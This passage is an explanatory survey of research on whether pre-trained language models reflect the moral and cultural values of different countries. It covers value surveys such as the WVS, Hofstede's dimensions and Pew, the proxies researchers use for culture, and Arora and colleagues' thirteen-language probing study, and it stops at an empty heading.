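# Moral and cultural values in pre-trained language models, and the missing definition of culture

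## Values, moral norms and culture: what is being looked for in a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. People wrote most of that text, including their views on marriage, God, money, authority and what others should not do, so a model that predicts their words well picks up some of their opinions. Since about 2020, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have tried to establish whether language models represent the moral norms and values of all the world's cultures or mainly those of English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

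Most studies ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in various countries. A smaller, newer group examines the model's internal activations as it processes text. The results of both depend a good deal on which model, training stage and survey researchers choose beforehand, and on what they count as a culture.

### How developers make the models

In pre-training, the model predicts hidden or upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words) in an enormous quantity of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make its next predictions slightly better. The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training uses example answers and human or machine preferences to make it a better one.

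Companies rarely publish the details of how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. The institute pre-trained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and similar material. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the next stage used long documents. In post-training, the model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the stages before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

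Values can enter a language model during pre-training or post-training. Pre-training text comes from a very large, unplanned mix of writers, whereas a development team chooses the post-training examples on purpose. A test of a finished chatbot measures both influences together. Testing the pre-trained model alone separates them less cleanly than it used to, because the boundary between the stages is less clear. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later training.

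Models also differ in the kind of guess they learn to make. Some fill in a blank in a sentence, using the words on both sides of it. BERT, from 2018, is the best-known example. Others predict the next word using only the words before it. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds by training matched pairs on the same data. The models in each pair differed only in the guessing task and in whether they could use later words. The fill-in-the-blank models were better at classifying and retrieving text, while the next-word models were better at writing it. Most developers wanted models that could write, so the field moved to next-word models, though BERT's basic version was still downloaded 90 million times in March 2025.

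This difference determines how researchers can ask a model about values. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) studied blank-filling models, which cannot hold a conversation. They therefore rewrote survey items as sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and compared each model's scores for "important" and "unimportant". A researcher with a post-trained next-word model can paste in the questionnaire unchanged.

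### Values, norms and what "inclusion" could mean

Arora and colleagues distinguish values from moral norms. Following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, they define a value as a basic belief of a person or group about what is desirable. A moral norm is a group's shared judgment that an action is right, wrong or acceptable. For example, "Family should matter a great deal in life" expresses a value, while "Divorce is wrong" expresses a norm if enough people in the group agree. The two are connected, and the surveys mix them; the World Values Survey has a category for ethical values and norms. The distinction is still worth keeping because a model could reflect one and miss the other, and some studies test only one.

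Moral norms can differ greatly between countries. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In both Germany and Sweden, 5% of adults said that homosexuality is morally wrong, compared with 39% in the United States, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria. If a teacher in Nigeria asks a chatbot how parents will react to a lesson on homosexuality, and the model has absorbed mostly Swedish attitudes, its forecast will be badly wrong, and the teacher may have no way of noticing before the lesson.

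That is a small case of the inclusion problem, in which models represent some cultures' knowledge, norms and values well and others poorly or not at all. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), who reviewed more than 90 papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, report that almost all the studies comparing regions or languages found that models were more biased towards Western culture or English, or handled them better. They add that users who find a system ignorant of their culture come to distrust it and may stop using it, and that models that reinforce dominant cultures could make the world's cultures more alike.

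"Represent" is a slippery verb here, and people who ask for more inclusive models may be asking for quite different things:

- **Knowledge.** The model can state correctly what a group's norms are, for instance that nearly all Nigerians in the survey disapprove of homosexuality.
- **Perspective.** When a user asks it to answer as a member of the group, its answers resemble the ones that members give.
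- **Default.** With no group mentioned, the model's answers already resemble the group's. It is convenient to say that the model "holds" the group's values, and nobody who says so need suppose that it believes anything.

A good anthropologist has the knowledge, and perhaps the perspective, without the default. The distinction matters in practice for models because they can in principle have the knowledge and perspective of every group at once, but no single default can match every group. One default answer about homosexuality, for example, will not agree with the norms of both Sweden and Nigeria. A developer could vary the default with the user's language or location, but would then have to decide whose norms count within Nigeria. It is also unclear whether agreement is always good. Arora and colleagues, who want models to reflect cultures more faithfully, also point out that some cultural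 values harm parts of the society that holds them.

### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

Culture has no agreed definition, and Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study in their review that explicitly defined it. Studies instead use measurable proxies for culture. Demographic proxies, such as country, language or religion, identify whose culture is being studied, and semantic proxies, such as values, food or kinship terms, identify which part of it.

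The usual source of data on values is the World Values Survey (WVS), which an international network of researchers has run in waves since 1981. Wave 7 began in 2017, and sources give end dates ranging from 2020 to 2022. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), interviewers asked samples of the general population 259 questions in local languages. The topics include happiness, trust, religion, migration, corruption and politics. The survey is useful for testing models because the WVS publishes results for each question by country, so a researcher can give a model the same question and compare its answers with people's.

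Survey data can go out of date, though, because moral views change. Evans and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who call divorce morally wrong fell from 59% to 30%, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) still compares the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models to 101 WVS questions with human answers from wave 7. An eighth wave started in January 2024 and is intended to cover more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). When a model's answers differ from those in an old survey, the model may be wrong about the country, or the survey may be out of date.

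Geert Hofstede's dimensions are older still. Hofstede worked in personnel research at IBM, where staff in dozens of countries filled in more than 100,000 questionnaires about pay, bosses and working conditions. He noticed that the clearest patterns appeared when he averaged the answers by country. Secretaries answered differently from engineers, but the secretaries put the countries in the same order as the engineers did. From these averages he derived four dimensions, which he published in 1980, and later research added two. Each runs roughly from 0 to 100. Hofstede's website, in *The 6D model of national culture*, explains them along these lines:

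| Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Individualism | People feel independent and make their own choices, instead of seeing themselves as parts of a larger whole |
| Power distance | The less powerful accept and expect an unequal distribution of power |
| Masculinity | Society endorses the use of force, expects men to be tough and keeps gender roles far apart |
| Uncertainty avoidance | The unknown causes anxiety, and people want fixed habits and rituals (this is not the same as avoiding risk) |
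| Long-term orientation | The world is in flux, and one should prepare for the future; at the low end the past is the moral compass |
| Indulgence | Following one's impulses is good; at the low end life is hard and duty is normal |

The standard complaint is that all this equates a culture with a country. Brendan McSweeney, one of Hofstede's most persistent critics, goes further in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*. He calls national culture "a highly contested notion", with disputes over whether it exists and whether questionnaires could measure it if it did. According to Hofstede's own site, there is quite a bit of variation within countries, and its world maps are best read as rough climate maps. That imprecision seems acceptable in a map, but it is more worrying when a researcher treats a country's score as the correct answer and marks a model against it.

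Pew's surveys deal with moral norms. In the 2013 round, which Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?* summarises, interviewers in 40 countries asked about extramarital affairs, gambling, homosexuality, abortion, premarital sex, alcohol, divorce and contraceptives. The 2025 round dropped premarital sex, added marijuana and pornography, and covered 25 countries. Respondents could call each behaviour morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The third option makes it harder to give each country a single score. In 2013, 47% of French respondents called affairs unacceptable, 12% called them acceptable, and 40% said they were not a moral issue. A study that scores countries on a scale from wrong to right has to decide whether these answers put France in the middle of the scale or partly off it.

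Pew's data also illustrate the problem with using country as a proxy for culture. In Mexico, 70% of adults with less than a secondary education think marijuana use is wrong, compared with 39% of those with more schooling. Religion is not a much better proxy, since 93% of Muslims in Indonesia consider abortion wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel.

The Inglehart–Welzel map uses value surveys to plot each country as a point on two axes. Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the WVS, found that these two dimensions accounted for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty variables. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe them in *Exploring the Unknown*. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional societies stress religion, deference to authority, family ties and national pride, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide.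 The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Societies at the survival end are concerned with economic and physical security, have low trust, and are intolerant of foreigners and homosexuals, while those at the self-expression end show the opposite pattern. Inglehart and Welzel departed from national borders when they had too few Islamic societies to work with, treating the Muslim respondents in Nigeria and in India as separate countries.

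The map is not neutral, either. The announcement of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls the general drift towards the secular, self-expressive corner an "emancipatory moral progression". One can use the coordinates without accepting that judgement, but it would be a mistake to infer that a model is morally more advanced because it sits near Sweden.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed OpenAI's models on the map by asking each one the ten questions from which the map is computed and plotting its answers as if it were another country. When the prompt described the respondent only as an average human being, GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the prompt described someone born and living in Jordan, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland increased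 the distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. By this measure, GPT-4o's default answers were much closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, but it matched Jordan better than Finland when asked to answer as someone from each country. Whether a model includes Jordan therefore depends on whether one means its default answers or its answers when prompted to take a Jordanian perspective.

### From answers and internal states to a correlation

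Tao and colleagues ran a black-box study, in which all the evidence came from models' answers. A white-box study examines or changes a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing a text. (A "probe" can mean either a prompt built for a test or a simple classifier trained on internal states.) Black-box methods work on any model that takes questions, even if its parameters are secret. But the answers can change with the wording, so Tao and colleagues averaged over ten versions of their prompt. Internal states may also contain information that the answers do not show. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six openly available models before and after post-training, and concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

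Both kinds of study often end in a correlation between model scores and survey scores. Arora and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order in which they put the countries. With *n* countries, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a country's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Rank correlation runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). Arora and colleagues chose it to test whether models pick up relative differences between cultures, not exact values. In the Pew figures for homosexuality, Sweden is at 5, the United States at 39, Indonesia at 93 and Nigeria at 96. An imaginary model that gives 50, 51, 52 and 53 would score 1, although it is 45 points too high for Sweden and 43 too low for Nigeria. If it swapped Indonesia and Nigeria, which are three points apart in the survey,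 its score would fall to 0.8. A model can therefore have a high rank correlation even if it flattens nearly every difference between countries.

A low correlation is not conclusive either when there are few countries. With 13 countries, as in Arora and colleagues' study, ρ has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate real relationship could easily miss that threshold.

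A model could agree with survey data without having learned anything about values. Rich countries tend to sit in one corner of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and Inglehart and Welzel could explain 76% of the variation along the survival–self-expression axis from economic variables alone. A model that had learned which countries are rich, but nothing about what people there believe, would probably correlate quite well with that axis. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other, so geography could produce agreement too. *The Culture Within* (2026), a white-box study, tests this by comparing distances between countries inside three models with distances in the WVS, for all 903 pairs of 43 countries. The correlations were 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52, and fell to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44 after the effect of geography was removed. Location therefore doesn't explain all of the agreement, though in two of the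 models the remaining correlation is fairly weak. The study limits its result to agreement with this survey measure, "not with culture in general".

Agreement on a questionnaire also does not guarantee anything about how a model behaves in other tasks. People's answers to the WVS correlate with their behavior, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a language model, which may produce its answers in a very different way and is mostly used for emails, essays and advice.

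## The review that found no study defining culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues began their review partly to learn how language model researchers define culture. They did not expect to find that nobody had defined it, according to *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024), an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where several of them worked. With no definitions to compare, they classified what the researchers had measured. Their classification has held up well, but the claim that nobody had defined culture is slightly too strong.

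### From definitions to datasets

The team searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on natural language processing, along with Google Scholar and the proceedings of NeurIPS and the Web Conference. Their keywords included "culture", "norms", "values", "moral" and "ethics". They sifted the results by hand and kept 90 papers from 2020 to 2024. They left out studies of speech and images, studies that did not involve large language models, and techniques for making models more inclusive.

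The reviewers meant to label each paper with its definition of culture, its method of testing the model, and the languages and cultures it covered. When they found no definitions, they replaced the first label with the type of data each paper used to represent cultural differences. This was a reasonable substitute, because a researcher who doesn't define culture must still choose which questions to ask and which groups to compare, and those choices imply a definition. If a paper's dataset consists of questions about Indonesian food, for example, its implied definition of culture is what Indonesians eat.

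The final twelve labels emerged from reading the papers. Seven are demographic proxies: region, language, ethnicity, race, religion, gender and education. The other five are semantic proxies: emotions and values, food and drink, social and political relations, basic actions and technology, and names. All the semantic proxies except names come from a list of 21 areas of meaning that Bill Thompson and colleagues drew up in 2020 for a study of how culture influences words.

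The two kinds of proxy vary independently. If a researcher tests whether a model can name the festivals people celebrate in Indonesia, the country is the demographic proxy and festivals are the semantic one. The researcher could keep the festivals and replace the country with a religion, or keep Indonesia and ask about table manners. There is no reason to expect these tests to give the same result. A model could list every public holiday in Indonesia and fail to describe what Indonesians think of divorce, so a claim that it "represents Indonesian culture" means little unless we know which part of the culture the researcher tested.

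### What the papers measured

Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as a proxy, 35 used language, and 17 used both. Adilazuarda and colleagues do not say whether the 37 and the 35 include the 17. Their chart lists many papers under both headings, which suggests that the counts overlap. If so, 55 papers used at least one of the two proxies. If the three groups are separate, 89 did.

Region usually meant country, though one study covered only Jakarta because its researchers thought it too hard to define a general culture even within Indonesia, and another grouped more than 50 countries into five large blocks. Multilingual datasets typically covered four to eight languages. Studies usually compare a model's performance on a region or language with its performance on Western or American culture, or on English. The reviewers call this "sociologically problematic", since the West contains as many different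 groups and practices as anywhere else, but they accept it as a practical way to show that models represent other places less well.

Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 (45%) studied emotions and values. This is by far the largest group, though not a majority, as the reviewers call it. The reviewers suggest that values are popular because ready-made instruments exist for them, such as the WVS and the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas, and because they fit the growing interest in responsible AI. Fewer papers studied food and drink, including one with a set of questions about food customs and another with a collection of recipes adapted between Chinese and English. Much of what researchers know about cultural inclusion is therefore about how models answer questions on values.

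The reviewers found nothing on kinship, time, quantity, pronouns, spatial relations or the body, all of which come up constantly in ordinary language. Many languages have separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, so a model translating "uncle" into one of these languages has to choose between them. In Hindi, the right pronoun depends heavily on the social situation, and the reviewers cite work from 2023 which found that ChatGPT had learned only a simplified version of the conventions. They also found no study of "aboutness", their term for the topics people in a culture consider worth talking about, and they admit it is unclear how to build a dataset for it.

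The gap was slightly smaller than they thought. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) lists a 2022 paper by Vered Shwartz, "Good Night at 4 pm?!", on time expressions in different cultures.

Caste was almost absent too. The reviewers think this is because researchers took their demographic categories from Western discussions of diversity and inclusion, which focus on race and gender rather than caste. They cite one exception, a study by Preetam Dammu and colleagues, which MBZUAI describes in more detail. Dammu's team had eight models generate 1,920 conversations about hiring and scored the text for veiled forms of harm. The job applicants were Brahmin or Dalit in some conversations and white or Black in others. OpenAI's models did better than the open-source ones. But this study, like most work that uses race, gender or religion, is about prejudice against a group. It tests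 whether a model insults or stereotypes Dalits, and a model could pass without being able to describe accurately how Dalits live or what they value.

### How the papers questioned the models

Almost all the studies were black-box, and the reviewers divide their methods into multiple-choice ("discriminative") and free-text ("generative") probing. Their example of multiple-choice probing uses a question from the WVS. The prompt begins "Do people in [country] believe that" and asks whether claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between.

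They credit this prompt to Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, apparently by mistake. That paper used Hofstede's questionnaire, which has no such question. The wording matches a prompt in the appendix of Ramezani and Xu (2023), *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*.

When such a prompt names a country, it tests what the model knows about people there, and when no country is named, it tests the model's default. Adilazuarda and colleagues caution that a model with a biased default may still answer well about other cultures.

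In free-text probing, the model writes open-ended responses. One project gave a model a list of nationalities paired with traits, such as German and practical, and the model continued it with stereotypes of other nationalities. Free text can reveal things that no questionnaire writer thought to ask about, but it is much harder to score, and someone may have to read it all.

Most studies put the country and the question into a single prompt, but Cao and colleagues also tried longer conversations. They asked ChatGPT how important interesting work is to an average Chinese person, on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or none). Its score started at 1.5, then moved to 2.5 when they told it that Chinese people care more about challenge, self-improvement and contributing to society, and to 1.0 when they told it the opposite. This was only one question, but a score that changes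 this much after one remark from the user is not a very stable measure of what a model knows about China.

Small wording changes can matter as much. Ramezani and Xu estimated moral judgments from the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to words such as "right" and "wrong", and correlated them with survey answers. When they changed the template from "In [country] [topic] is" to "People in [country] believe [topic] is", the correlation with the WVS fell from 0.41 to 0.08, while the correlation with Pew's survey rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. How closely GPT-3 appears to match survey answers can therefore depend on both the template and the survey.

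This sensitivity is one reason the reviewers wanted white-box studies, which they expected to be easier to interpret and probably more robust. They found none on culture. Ramezani and Xu came closest by taking some of their moral scores from the list of numbers that a model called Sentence-BERT uses to represent a sentence, without asking the model for an answer. White-box studies of culture have appeared since, but *CultureMine* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) still found few among 378 papers.

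### Did nobody define culture?

The abstract of the 2024 review states that none of the studies explicitly define culture, but the introduction says that the papers either don't attempt a definition or use "very high-level definitions". A common one is "the way of life of a collective group of people", which distinguishes them from other groups. The reviewers also mention two richer accounts. Daniel Hershcovich and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language technology should attend to a culture's shared knowledge, its relevant topics, and its objectives and values. A survey by Liu and colleagues divided culture into what lies within people, between them and outside them. The reviewers like the first scheme as a concept but think it is hard to measure, and they find the second a little complicated.

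At least one of the 90 papers contradicts the abstract. Cao and colleagues give an explicit and reasonable definition: "we define culture as the combination of human beliefs, norms, and customs among groups."

However, the definition had no visible effect on their experiment. They put 24 of Hofstede's questions to ChatGPT, including how important it is to have a boss one can respect, and calculated six scores for each of five countries. The questions hardly touch on customs. They also used each country's main language to represent its culture, though they acknowledged in their limitations section that language does not always match culture.

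The review's finding is best understood to mean that no study defined culture in a way that guides measurement. A researcher could use such a definition to decide which questions to ask, whom to count as members of the group, and which datasets to exclude. Defining culture as "the way of life of a group" doesn't exclude any dataset, since food, festivals, divorce and pronouns are all part of how people live.

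The review's claim that none of the studies tries to engage critically with the social science literature on culture is also too strong. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), another of the 90 papers, compares Hofstede's questionnaire with the WVS, the European Values Survey, a Chinese values survey and the GLOBE study, which tried to improve on Hofstede. It also justifies measuring values on the grounds that they stay constant while practices and symbols keep changing. One may disagree, but this is a social science argument about what to measure. The paper does not, however, address whether a national questionnaire can capture a culture, which is presumably the kind of engagement the reviewers had in mind.

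The reviewers do not claim to supply the missing definition. They consider a single definition for all studies "virtually impossible", call the use of proxies sensible, and ask only that researchers state which proxies their datasets represent. It is therefore odd that *CAReDiO* (2025), a paper on training models to match particular cultures, cites the review for a definition of culture. That definition, which lists values, social norms, interpersonal behaviours, customs and so on, also excludes very little.

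### Newer counts

Chakraborty and colleagues counted proxies again in 2026, in a much larger collection of papers:

| | Adilazuarda and colleagues | Chakraborty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 90 | 378 |
| Period | 2020 to 2024 | Mostly the five years up to the end of 2025 |
| Scope | Studies of culture in large language models, text only | New datasets and systems in all of language technology, including images and translation |
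| Proxies per paper | As many as apply | The main one |
| Language | 35 papers (39%) | 72.8% |
| Region or country | 37 papers (41%) | 22.2% |
| Anything else | Not given as a total | 5% |

The figures do not show that language has nearly doubled its share at the expense of geography, because the two reviews count studies differently and cover different kinds of papers. A study that questions a model about Egypt in Arabic counts under both headings in the 2024 review but under only one in 2026. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted papers with a new dataset or method, so they discarded those that only test existing models on existing datasets. This probably removed some studies that put a published survey to a chatbot, where country is the natural unit. They also included translation, where the natural unit is language. Their papers come mainly from the ACL Anthology, and in the larger of their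 two searches they kept only papers of more than six pages.

Both counts do support the claim that researchers rarely use anything other than language or place as their main way of saying whose culture they mean. Even within these two proxies, a few groups get most of the attention. Among the 235 papers in the newer collection that use language and cover at most ten groups, more than half include English and about a third include Chinese. Together these papers cover 113 languages, but only nine languages appear in 20 or more papers. The 50 comparable papers that use geography cover 79 places, of which only nine appear in more than five papers.

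Values may also be less dominant than they were. Chakraborty and colleagues found over 100 new datasets that test cultural knowledge and over 50 that concern behaving in line with a culture's values. The change of scope could explain part of this as well, since they set out to collect datasets. Value surveys and theories from the social sciences were among the least common sources for the datasets, which they interpret as trading conceptual rigour for scale and convenience.

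Neither review had an independent way to decide which papers were about culture. Both began with keywords, and Chakraborty and colleagues, who offer no definition of their own, explicitly let each paper's authors decide whether their work was cultural. Their count could easily miss a study of politeness in Korean that never mentions "culture" in its title or abstract, although few people would deny that politeness is cultural.

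Individual studies since 2024 fit the same pattern. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests reward models, which score answers during post-training, on ten cultures and labels the cultures with the names of languages. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) is more open on the semantic side, because it draws on a survey that asked people in nine countries which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. But it still groups the respondents by country, which it describes as the norm in the field.

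*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises a benchmark, or standard test, called SEAExam for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label despite their differences. It also criticises many other benchmarks for treating a few annotators as representative of a whole group. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 105 benchmarks by Wu and colleagues found that 97.1% focused on majority groups. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) draws on more than 50 papers, including the same review, and concludes that researchers still approximate culture through partial proxies. Bagheri Nezhad thinks this is partly unavoidable, and that the danger is in calling a test "cross-cultural" when it covers only a small part of culture.

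### What researchers admit about their own proxies

Many researchers know about these problems. Zhou and colleagues read the limitations sections of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that explicitly mention culture, and counted what the authors conceded:

| Limitation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The study covers only a few cultures | 40% |
| The chosen proxy cannot fully represent culture | 37% |
| The categories hide variation within groups | 28% |
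| Culture changes over time, but the data do not | 12% |

The percentages overlap because a paper can list several problems. Another 14% raised concerns about stereotypes, for instance that a model might learn them from a dataset of cultural facts. Zhou and colleagues argue that such problems all stem from the lack of a theory of culture, and they propose borrowing one from sociocultural linguistics.

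The limitation researchers admit most often is that they covered too few countries. It is also the most comfortable to admit, because a researcher who covered five can promise to cover fifty next time with the same method. The other three limitations are harder to deal with because adding countries doesn't fix them. For example, if a national average misrepresents Nigeria, averages for other countries will have the same problem.

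The table counts only the problems that papers admit to, so it is a poor guide to how common the problems are. Only 12% of the papers mention change over time, but most datasets in the field are fixed collections that will go out of date. Masoud and colleagues are among the 12%, even though they preferred values to practices on the grounds that values stay constant. The coding also misses some admissions. Ramezani and Xu warn that averaging reduces the moral views within a culture to a single point. This is surely a concern about variation within groups, but Zhou and colleagues recorded the paper only under coverage and change over time.

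Zhou and colleagues marked only four of the 57 papers in the full list as discussing the limits of treating a language as the boundary of a culture.

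## Language as a stand-in for culture: survey questions in thirteen languages

Researchers can use language as a stand-in for culture because a multilingual model accepts the same sentence in, say, Turkish and Greek. If its answers differ, the model may have learned a difference between Turks and Greeks. In 2022 Arora and colleagues were the first to test this idea on values. They used three blank-filling models that each cover about 100 languages: mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT), XLM and XLM-R. None had been post-trained as an assistant, so any values in them had to come from the pre-training text.

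### From a question to a score

Arora and colleagues turned 24 questions from Hofstede's survey and more than 200 from the WVS into sentences with a blank, and paired each blank with two words for the opposite ends of the answer scale. For example, a question about military government became "Having the army rule is very ___", with "good" and "bad" as the two words.

A translation service may garble a sentence with a blank in it, so the researchers filled in the answer words before translating and removed them afterwards. To find each answer word in the translated sentence, they translated the word by itself and searched for the result. If it wasn't there, they used a program that matches words across languages, and if that failed, they found the word by hand.

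The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The score for the question is

score = log P(first word) − log P(opposite word).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the German word for "good" a probability of 1% and the word for "bad" 8%. The German score is the natural logarithm of 1/8, or −2.08. If the Greek words get 2% and 4%, the Greek score is −0.69, and if both Korean words get 3%, the Korean score is 0. The model therefore ranks South Korea as most favourable to army rule and Germany as least. The other 91% of the German probability is spread over other words and does not affect the score.

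The weakness of this method is that the score depends on words as well as opinions, because the formula doesn't correct for how common the two words are in each language. Suppose Greek writers often preferred a synonym for "bad", and this alone halved the probability of the chosen word from 4% to 2%. The Greek score would rise to 0, level with South Korea's, without any change in Greek opinions of the army. Arora and colleagues tried adding synonyms, but these rarely fitted the sentence grammatically, and many were more than one word long.

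Some of the statements also have little to do with values. "Drug sale in the streets is ___ in my neighbourhood" is a sensible item for people answering a survey about security, but a language model has no neighbourhood. It is hard to see how its choice between "frequent" and "infrequent" could show what Serbs or Malaysians consider desirable.

### One language, one country

The surveys report results by country, so each language had to be matched to a country. Arora and colleagues kept a language if it was official in a country covered by both surveys, its speakers lived mostly in that country or a small region, and its Wikipedia had at least 10,000 articles. Thirteen languages qualified: Romanian, Greek, Urdu, Farsi, Tagalog, Indonesian, German, Malay, Bengali, Serbian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Korean.

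Using a language to represent one country works tolerably for Greek or Vietnamese. It works less well for German, which is also the main language of Austria and much of Switzerland, for Bengali, which has tens of millions of speakers in India, or for Urdu, which is not the first language of most Pakistanis. Minorities and diasporas also mean that the survey and the text cover different people. A Kurdish speaker in Diyarbakır can be part of the survey average for Turkey without ever writing in Turkish, while a Turkish speaker in Berlin may contribute to the Turkish text but not to the survey of Turkey. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their approach disregards such communities, but defend it as the closest approximation available.

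The rule also excluded English, Spanish, Arabic and French, which most of the world uses to communicate across borders. None of the thirteen countries is in Africa or the Americas. The study therefore could not test the common complaint that models favour the values of English-speaking countries.

Including the big languages creates a different problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* pairs Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and English with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. If an Arabic prompt names no country, the model's answer could be compared with any of three sets of survey answers, and the language of the question doesn't determine which set is right.

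### Different answers, but not the surveys' answers

The table gives the main results for the three models. The last column averages the correlations that Arora and colleagues report for 11 categories of WVS questions, such as migration and religious values.

| Model | Training text | Country pairs that differed significantly, WVS | Same, Hofstede | Average correlation with WVS scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
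| mBERT | Wikipedia | 51% | 0% | 0.15 |
| XLM | Wikipedia | 46% | 6% | 0.06 |
| XLM-R | Web pages | 42% | 10% | −0.01 |

On the WVS questions, about half of the 78 pairs of countries got clearly different scores. The Hofstede percentages are much lower, which Arora and colleagues attribute to comparing only six numbers per country. They take the WVS result to mean that the models preserve differences between cultures. That seems too generous, because differences in vocabulary or translation could also separate the languages. To tell whether the differences concern values, one has to compare them with the surveys.

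None of the 51 correlations between model scores and survey scores was significant, for either Hofstede's six dimensions or the 11 WVS categories. Each null result is weak evidence on its own, because with only 13 countries a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant. Even if the true correlation were 0.4, a sample of this size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

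The 51 correlations are a little more informative together. They average 0.04, and the highest is 0.50, for mBERT on science and technology. If the true correlation between the models and the surveys were generally 0.4, the results should have scattered around 0.4. A moderate match across all topics therefore looks unlikely, though there could still be one on particular topics. This is not a formal test, because the correlations all involve the same 13 countries and the models are related.

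Arora and colleagues also correlated scores within each country. Of 78 results, 8 were significant, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and two of the eight, both for Turkey, were strongly negative. The most striking result, a correlation of 0.99 between XLM-R's scores and Hofstede's for Pakistan, should not be taken seriously. It is based on six numbers, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) points out that Hofstede's published scores include an unreported constant that can differ for each dimension, so comparing one dimension with another is meaningless.

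The models often disagreed with each other too. On masculinity, the correlation between mBERT and XLM was −0.41, although both were trained on Wikipedia. But 13 of the 33 comparisons between models on WVS categories were significant, and on political interest all three models ranked the countries similarly. The models agreed with one another noticeably more than any of them agreed with the survey. They may have picked up something about the languages that the WVS doesn't measure, or may simply have responded similarly to the same translated sentences.

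### Why the match was so poor

Arora and colleagues expected the models to match the surveys better, because people's values show up in what they write. One of their explanations is that the people who wrote the training text are unrepresentative. Small groups of editors produce most of Wikipedia, and web pages over-represent people with good internet access. This is plausible, but XLM-R, which was trained on a far larger collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia, matched the WVS no better than the other two models.

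Bad translation is another possible explanation. Native speakers of six of the languages rated a sample of 26 sentences on how well they preserved the meaning. The average was 4.73 out of 5, with Bengali lowest at 4.04. Later evidence also suggests that translation is not the main problem, at least for chatbots and large European languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to official and machine translations of a 62-item questionnaire in Spanish and French. For nearly every model, the two sets of answers correlated at between 0.93 and 0.97. But a blank-filling score depends on just two words, so it is probably more sensitive to translation than a chatbot's answer to a whole question.

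Even professional translations can differ in meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives the example of a WVS question about "having casual sex". The official German version asks about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. If a model answers the two versions differently, some of the difference may come from the question.

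The hardest explanation to dismiss is that people express different values in their writing than in surveys. Arora and colleagues cite research that found this difference between Twitter posts and survey responses. Surveys also reach people who never write about politics or religion. If this were the full explanation, no model trained on text could match a survey, yet GPT-4o came close to Jordan's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map when Tao and colleagues named the country in an English prompt. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about Jordanian values, but that information may not be in Arabic, or may not be in a form that a fill-in-the-blank Arabic sentence can elicit.

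According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, Choenni and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with a newer model, mT5, and again found large differences between languages but only weak correlations with human answers. Further training, especially on multilingual data, improved the correlations slightly.

### Changing the language of the prompt

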